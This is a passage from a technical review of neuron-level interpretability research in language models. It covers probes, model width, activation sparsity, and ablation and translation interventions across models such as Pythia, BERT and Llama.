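The circuit of 200 neurons runs through all the layers and includes the neurons that detect the subject, carry its number forward and promote the verb. Its size therefore doesn't show that grammatical number is spread over 200 neurons. A probe might still be able to read whether the subject is plural from a single neuron in one layer.

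Cammarata argues more broadly that neurons are the natural units of most networks. In the audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of the poles in small samples were free of arbitrary mixtures.

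The share of neurons interpreted rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 90%, but Zvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. Most of the rise comes from better tools and a different definition rather than larger models, since Hindustan Times reported a newer estimate of about 70% for the older model, GPT-2 XL. At most 20 percentage points could reflect the newer model, and even this comparison mixes whole neurons with poles.

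The essay makes one comparison at a fixed model size. Cammarata and colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Networks of equal width can therefore differ greatly in how interpretable their neurons appear, so a study of width should also keep the architecture the same, as it largely is in the Pythia family.

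According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Neel Nanda, and he doubts that explaining some of a neuron's behaviour guarantees a complete picture. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion from Cammarata's company, addresses part of this objection by testing how well short descriptions predict when neurons fire, and includes baselines from random directions.

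In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic focused on what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has one meaning. It promotes the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Because probes use only activations, a probe for password cracking might select this neuron and then produce false positives on Bible commentary. A sparse probe can therefore have low precision even when the neuron it uses has a single role in the rest of the network.

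Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. This complicates the finding that facts about people gain dedicated neurons in larger Pythia models. A probe may be able to read someone's occupation from a single neuron even if the model's knowledge of it involves many others.

Single neurons are not necessarily the best detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used no labelled examples when choosing neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labels.

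### Varying only width and activation sparsity

The cleanest evidence about width comes from much smaller language models. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 networks on short children's stories. All have five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and all trained on the same data in the same order from the same random seed. They differ in only two respects:

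- The number of neurons per layer is 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384.
- The number of neurons that can be active at once in a layer, K, is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. After the ReLU, the network keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

The grid includes the layer widths of both Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B, without the differences in depth and residual stream that complicate comparing the two models.

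Across the grid, the networks' prediction error was close to

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Widening a layer from 2,048 to 16,384 neurons at the same K lowers the loss by about 8%. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises it by about 3%, which a layer 2.3 times as wide makes up for.

To see whether single neurons had clear meanings, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe the texts that activated a neuron most strongly. It then used only that description to judge whether the neuron was active in 20 other examples, half of which activated it. The scores are averages over 100 random neurons. The last column corrects them for chance as before, with a null score of 0.5.

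| Network | Neurons per layer | Score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited activity | 256 | 0.565 | 0.13 |
| Unlimited activity | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited activity | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| At most 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.73 |

The paper's main result is a 43% improvement over the network with 1,024 neurons, which has the same prediction error as the sparse one. The unrestricted network of equal width is a more useful comparison for identifying the cause. Making the layer 32 times as wide raised the score by 0.10, and limiting activity at that width raised it by another 0.20. Width therefore accounts for about a third of the total gain, and activation sparsity for the rest.

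Even the gain from width is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.51 to 0.61 for the narrowest unrestricted network and 0.61 to 0.72 for the widest, so the two just touch. Heap and colleagues found that explanation scores for autoencoder latents can be high even in large networks with random weights, and this experiment has no untrained networks to rule out a similar effect. The test may also favour sparse networks, because rarely active neurons have fewer weak activations that a short description would miss.

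These scores measure how easily someone can describe a neuron, not how many neurons a concept needs. If a wide layer had separate neurons for loud bangs, shouting and barking, each might be easier to describe than a general neuron for noise, but the concept of noise would be less localised.

The sparse network with 8,192 neurons per layer also had small circuits. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the full network gave to its prediction, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The circuits are small partly because the network allows no more than 40 of its 40,960 neurons to be active at any one token. Comparing the 12 neurons here with the 200 in Llama would be misleading because of this limit and because the studies used different tasks and different ways of switching neurons off.

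Korznikov and colleagues then trained a smaller layer without the activity limit to imitate a sparse one. Each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Cammarata, by contrast, reports that smaller networks form coarser concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. The imitating layer had to reproduce all the distinctions made by the larger one, whereas the small versions of InceptionV1 could learn fewer. Compression may therefore cause superposition when a layer has to preserve every distinction, and coarser neurons when it does not.

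The known neurons can also be used to test autoencoders as a way to compare networks. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time, to match the layer's neurons. For each neuron, they found the latent with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder, while the best of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would reach about 0.24. Two networks could therefore seem to differ in localisation only because an autoencoder recovered one network's units better than the other's.

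Unused neurons complicate comparisons at the largest width, 16,384 neurons per layer. With K = 8, 22.9% of the neurons in these networks were almost never active, even though the researchers regularly reset such neurons during training. Counting only the roughly 12,600 working neurons would make a concept's share of the layer about 30% larger but would not change its neuron count.

Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 networks, with snapshots from every tenth of training. Running the same sparse probes and control tasks on the versions with 2,048 and 16,384 neurons would show whether neurons split when only the width changes. Every network started from the same seed, so measuring how much the results vary by chance would also require new training runs.

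## Whether the network uses the neurons a probe finds

A sparse probe can score higher than its control task and its untrained baseline at every width and still select neurons that have no effect on the network's output, because the measures so far use only activations and labels. A neuron's effect on the rest of the network also depends on its output weights, which are the column of the matrix C that carries its activation into the residual stream, and on how later layers process the result. If those weights are close to zero, a neuron can detect French perfectly without changing any prediction.

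Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found 229 neurons in Pythia 70M that distinguished German from English text with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Switching off most of them individually had no noticeable effect on how well the model predicted either language. Even the most useful one, neuron 669 in layer 3, distinguished the languages well before the model made much use of it. Its F1 had reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but switching it off raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100.

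### Ablation and translation

Researchers test whether a network uses certain neurons by changing their activations and running the remaining layers. Ablation sets the neurons to a fixed value, usually zero, to remove the information they carry. Translation instead shifts them towards the mean of another class. If q(z) is the mean activation vector for examples with the value z, translating neuron i from z to z′ gives

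aᵢ + αᵢ (q(z′)ᵢ − q(z)ᵢ)

where αᵢ sets the size of the step. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3 on French text and 1 on English text. Ablation sets it to 0 everywhere. Translation from French to English with α = 1 subtracts 2 from it on French text.

If ablating a neuron makes a model worse at French but not at other languages, the model depends on that neuron for French. If nothing changes, the model may not use the neuron, or something else may have made up for its loss. Translation can show that later layers respond to the neurons as the labels suggest, for example by producing English words, but not that the model needs those neurons.

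The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. In the example, zero is lower than the average for either language, so it acts on later layers as strong evidence against French. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, warns that zeros can cause disruptions that never occur naturally. Alternatives are the neuron's mean on some reference text, its activation on another input (resampling), or the constant that harms the model's performance least (optimal ablation). *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), setting language-specific neurons to 0 did not suppress the language. Suppression required a value of −1 in Llama 3.1 8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, which pushes the neurons away from the language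 and so resembles translation more than ablation.

### Changing gender and tense in BERT

Antverg and Belinkov compared the two interventions in multilingual BERT, using English, Spanish and French. They proceeded as follows:

1. Rank a layer's 768 dimensions for a property such as tense, with the linear, Gaussian or probeless method.
2. Change the top k dimensions of every word that has the property.
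3. Run the remaining layers and record which word the model predicts.
4. Count the predictions that keep the lemma (the dictionary form) but change the property. For tense, turning "makes" into "made" counts, but turning it into "prepared" does not.

For Spanish gender at layer 2, translating the top 50 dimensions of the probeless ranking made 49% of predictions wrong. In 37% of all predictions, the model kept the lemma and changed the gender. Ablating the same 50 dimensions made only 1% of predictions wrong and never changed the gender while keeping the lemma.

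Ablation was just as uninformative elsewhere. In most cases, the researchers could set about 400 dimensions of layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 of layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors. After they zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. This is probably because BERT stores grammatical information redundantly, so the remaining dimensions still indicate the original gender. Translation can override them because it adds evidence for the other gender. Translation also used very large steps, with α falling from 8 for the top-ranked dimension to 0 for the lowest, so some translated activations may lie far outside their normal range.

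The table compares the three rankings at layer 2. Each entry is the share of predictions with the right lemma and a changed property, measured at the point where translating more dimensions stopped helping. The number of dimensions translated at that point is in brackets.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
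| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The probeless ranking usually came last in the probing experiments. Here, across these properties and all three layers, it had the highest share in five of nine cases and never needed more dimensions than the others. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it selects dimensions the model uses more.

However, the test's design favours the probeless ranking. It picks the dimensions with the largest differences between class means, and translation moves each dimension by a multiple of that difference, so this ranking's interventions are the largest. Scaling all the interventions to the same total size would be fairer. Comparing the other two rankings reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the linear ranking shares many of its choices with the probeless one. The Gaussian ranking gave more accurate probes on small sets, but the linear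 ranking did better under translation in eight of the nine cases.

### Ablation effects in small and large models

On average, larger Pythia models represent concepts with fewer neurons, yet switching off one of those neurons harms performance less. Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero throughout each text. The loss on French rose by 8% in Pythia 70M and by 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B, while the loss on other languages barely changed.

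One explanation is that the larger model has other French neurons that can perform the same function. Another is that the larger model divides its processing of French among more neurons, so each contributes less. The effect shrank by a factor of 40, and Pythia 6.9B has about 43 times as many neurons in total as Pythia 70M. That would fit the second explanation, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

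Ablating several neurons together would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a large model has 40 French neurons and ablating any one raises the loss by 0.2%. If each makes its own small contribution, ablating all 40 should raise the loss by roughly 8%. If they duplicate each other, the loss should barely change until only a few are left, then rise steeply. A researcher could find the 40 neurons by repeating the sparse search, each time excluding those already found.

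*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) took six neurons associated with "an" before a vowel and tested every combination of them. It switched off nearly all other neurons in the same layers so that they could not compensate. It measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Removing any one of the six gave a divergence of only 0.06 to 0.07, but removing several could disrupt the prediction substantially. In another group, involved in copying from earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundancy therefore differs between behaviours within a model. It also depends on the input, since *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found interchangeable groups of neurons more often when the model's prediction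 was uncertain.

A third explanation is that later layers compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the correct prediction, and late MLP layers suppressed that prediction less. Researchers can detect such reactions by comparing a component's total effect, which includes them, with its direct effect, measured with all later layers held at their original outputs. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that neurons in the final MLP layer partly compensate for a missing attention head. Both studies ablated attention components, so they do not show how strongly a model compensates for one missing MLP neuron.

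The effect of a single neuron is sometimes too small to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), ablating one of a model's 250,880 neurons typically changed the loss by 0.000024, while rounding alone could change it by about 0.0001. These neurons were not chosen for a concept, but the result shows why a study of large models should report the smallest effect it can detect.

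Single neurons can still be vital in large models. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) masked three neurons in Qwen 2.5 72B, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from single digits to tens of thousands. Those neurons support language in general rather than one concept. For language-specific neurons, the evidence on size is mixed:

- In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), amplifying such neurons raised perplexity more in smaller models.
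- In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), switching off sets of neurons harmed Hindi and Chinese more in Llama 3 8B than in Llama 3.2 1B.

### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Researchers also ablate the direction a linear probe finds. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation vector h with h − (h·w)w and measure how much worse the model performs. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang shows that ablating this direction usually fails to remove the concept.

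Neither a large nor a small drop in performance after ablating a probe's direction shows whether the model depends on the concept. Suppose a layer has two dimensions that both contain the label y, so h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second dimension. If the model also uses the first dimension, its performance collapses even though the label is still in the layer. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change even though it depends on the label.

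Jiang tested this with small four-layer models whose layers have 128 dimensions. They included transformers and Mamba models, which carry a running state along the sequence instead of using attention. There were three tasks:

- Parity: decide at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- Dyck: give the current nesting depth in a sequence of brackets.
- Permutations: combine a series of rearrangements of three objects and name the overall result.

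After each ablation, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. Across all tasks and models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs. On Dyck, for example, probe accuracy at a transformer's first layer was 1.000 both before and after ablation, and on parity, probe accuracy at a Mamba layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. The effect on the models' own accuracy varied far more. The transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy on Dyck, while no model lost more than 4.9% on parity or permutations.

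In a stronger test, the researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance or the process reaches a set limit. The researcher then runs the model without any of these directions. Because deleting many directions can itself harm the model, Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the loss of accuracy on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (a fall to chance).

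| Task | Model | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Permutations | Mamba | 97 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Dyck | Transformer | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Dyck | Mamba | 32 | 0.564 | 0.032 |

On parity and permutations, ablating a single direction had suggested that the models hardly used the information the probes read, but this test reverses that conclusion. For Dyck, the table stops at 32 directions because removing 100 random directions lowered the transformer's performance by 0.586.

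In one of the runs behind Mamba's low average on parity, removing 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the model still solved the task. It may have relied on a nonlinear encoding, which this method cannot remove.

Width affects this test too. Jiang repeated it on fine-tuned versions of Pythia 160M and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, both with 768 dimensions. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within the limit of 256 removed directions, and Jiang concludes that the wider layers hold the information much more redundantly. But 256 directions are only a third of these layers' width, whereas the limit of 100 in the small models was 78% of their width. On parity, Jiang removed more directions from Pythia than from the small transformer (an average of 140 against 96, counting runs that stopped at the limit), but a smaller share of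 the width (18% against 75%). The two models also differ in depth and training, so width may not be the cause of this difference.

Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can also mislead. In Pythia 160M on Dyck, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but ablating a single direction did the most damage at layer 7.

The same check would work for a sparse probe. After ablating the k selected neurons, a researcher can repeat the whole search on the rest of the layer. If k other neurons predict the concept as well as the first k did, the ablation has not tested whether the network needs the concept. As in the first search, the researcher needs to compare the score with a null score computed at the same width.

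### Eliciting a task from a few dimensions

Interventions can also test whether a small set of units is enough to produce a behaviour. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, did this for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit out of three words. Given only "Ecuador", a model has no way to know that it should answer "Quito". Ten solved examples in the prompt would make the task clear. Ernst and colleagues instead added fixed amounts to a few activations, which they chose as follows:

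1. Compare each activation's average on prompts with ten examples and on prompts with none.
2. Estimate how much adding this difference would raise the score of the correct answer.
3. Keep the n activations with the largest estimated effects.
4. Repeatedly adjust which activations to change and by how much, since their effects interact.

Changing 64 activations raised three models' average scores from 1–4% to 86–89% on tasks whose answer is not in the prompt, and from 3–28% to 96–98% on tasks whose answer is in the prompt. The test questions were new, so the intervention could not simply have stored the answers.

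Ernst and colleagues call these units neurons, but in this report's terms they are dimensions, because they are outputs of attention heads. These outputs have no privileged basis, so the number of dimensions needed may depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Their summary figure is "fewer than 0.1%" of these dimensions, but the percentage depends on the size of the model.

| Model | Dimensions in all heads | 64 dimensions as a share |
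|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 69,632 | 0.09% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86,016 | 0.07% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 147,456 | 0.04% |

In Qwen 3 8B, 4 to 32 dimensions were enough for a range of tasks, or about 0.003 to 0.02% of the total. Comparing such percentages across widths requires the counts as well. For example, 0.01% of all neurons is about one neuron in Pythia 70M and 52 in Pythia 6.9B. The total also grows with depth, so adding layers lowers the percentage even if the same 64 dimensions are still enough. A fair comparison would find the smallest set that reaches a fixed accuracy in each model.

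Eliciting a task from 64 dimensions does not show that the model normally depends on them, because other sets might work equally well. Some of the 64 may also not be specific to the task. When Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards 150 different concepts, using 256 dimensions for each, 81 dimensions appeared in more than 80% of the sets.

### Where probing and intervention agree

Probes and interventions agree most convincingly when switching off the neurons a probe finds harms only the concept in question, and has a larger effect than switching off random neurons. Gurnee and colleagues' French neurons meet the first condition. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tested both conditions in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off neurons identified with a culture raised perplexity most on text from that culture, while switching off random neurons had a negligible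 effect.

Probe and intervention results that agree in one model may not agree in another. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied two models trained on images and text. Probes were informative in both, but changing a single direction had the expected effect in Chameleon-7B and no clear effect in BAGEL.

The evidence on the German neuron in Pythia 70M is unusually complete because Quirke and colleagues also traced how the neuron affects the output. It separates German from English with an F1 of 0.97. Its output weights directly make common German tokens more likely, which accounts for part of the harm from switching it off. The rest comes through later neurons that detect and continue common German word sequences, but only when the German neuron is active. Switching off the German neuron more than doubled the loss on a set of three-token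 sequences chosen because they depend on these later neurons.
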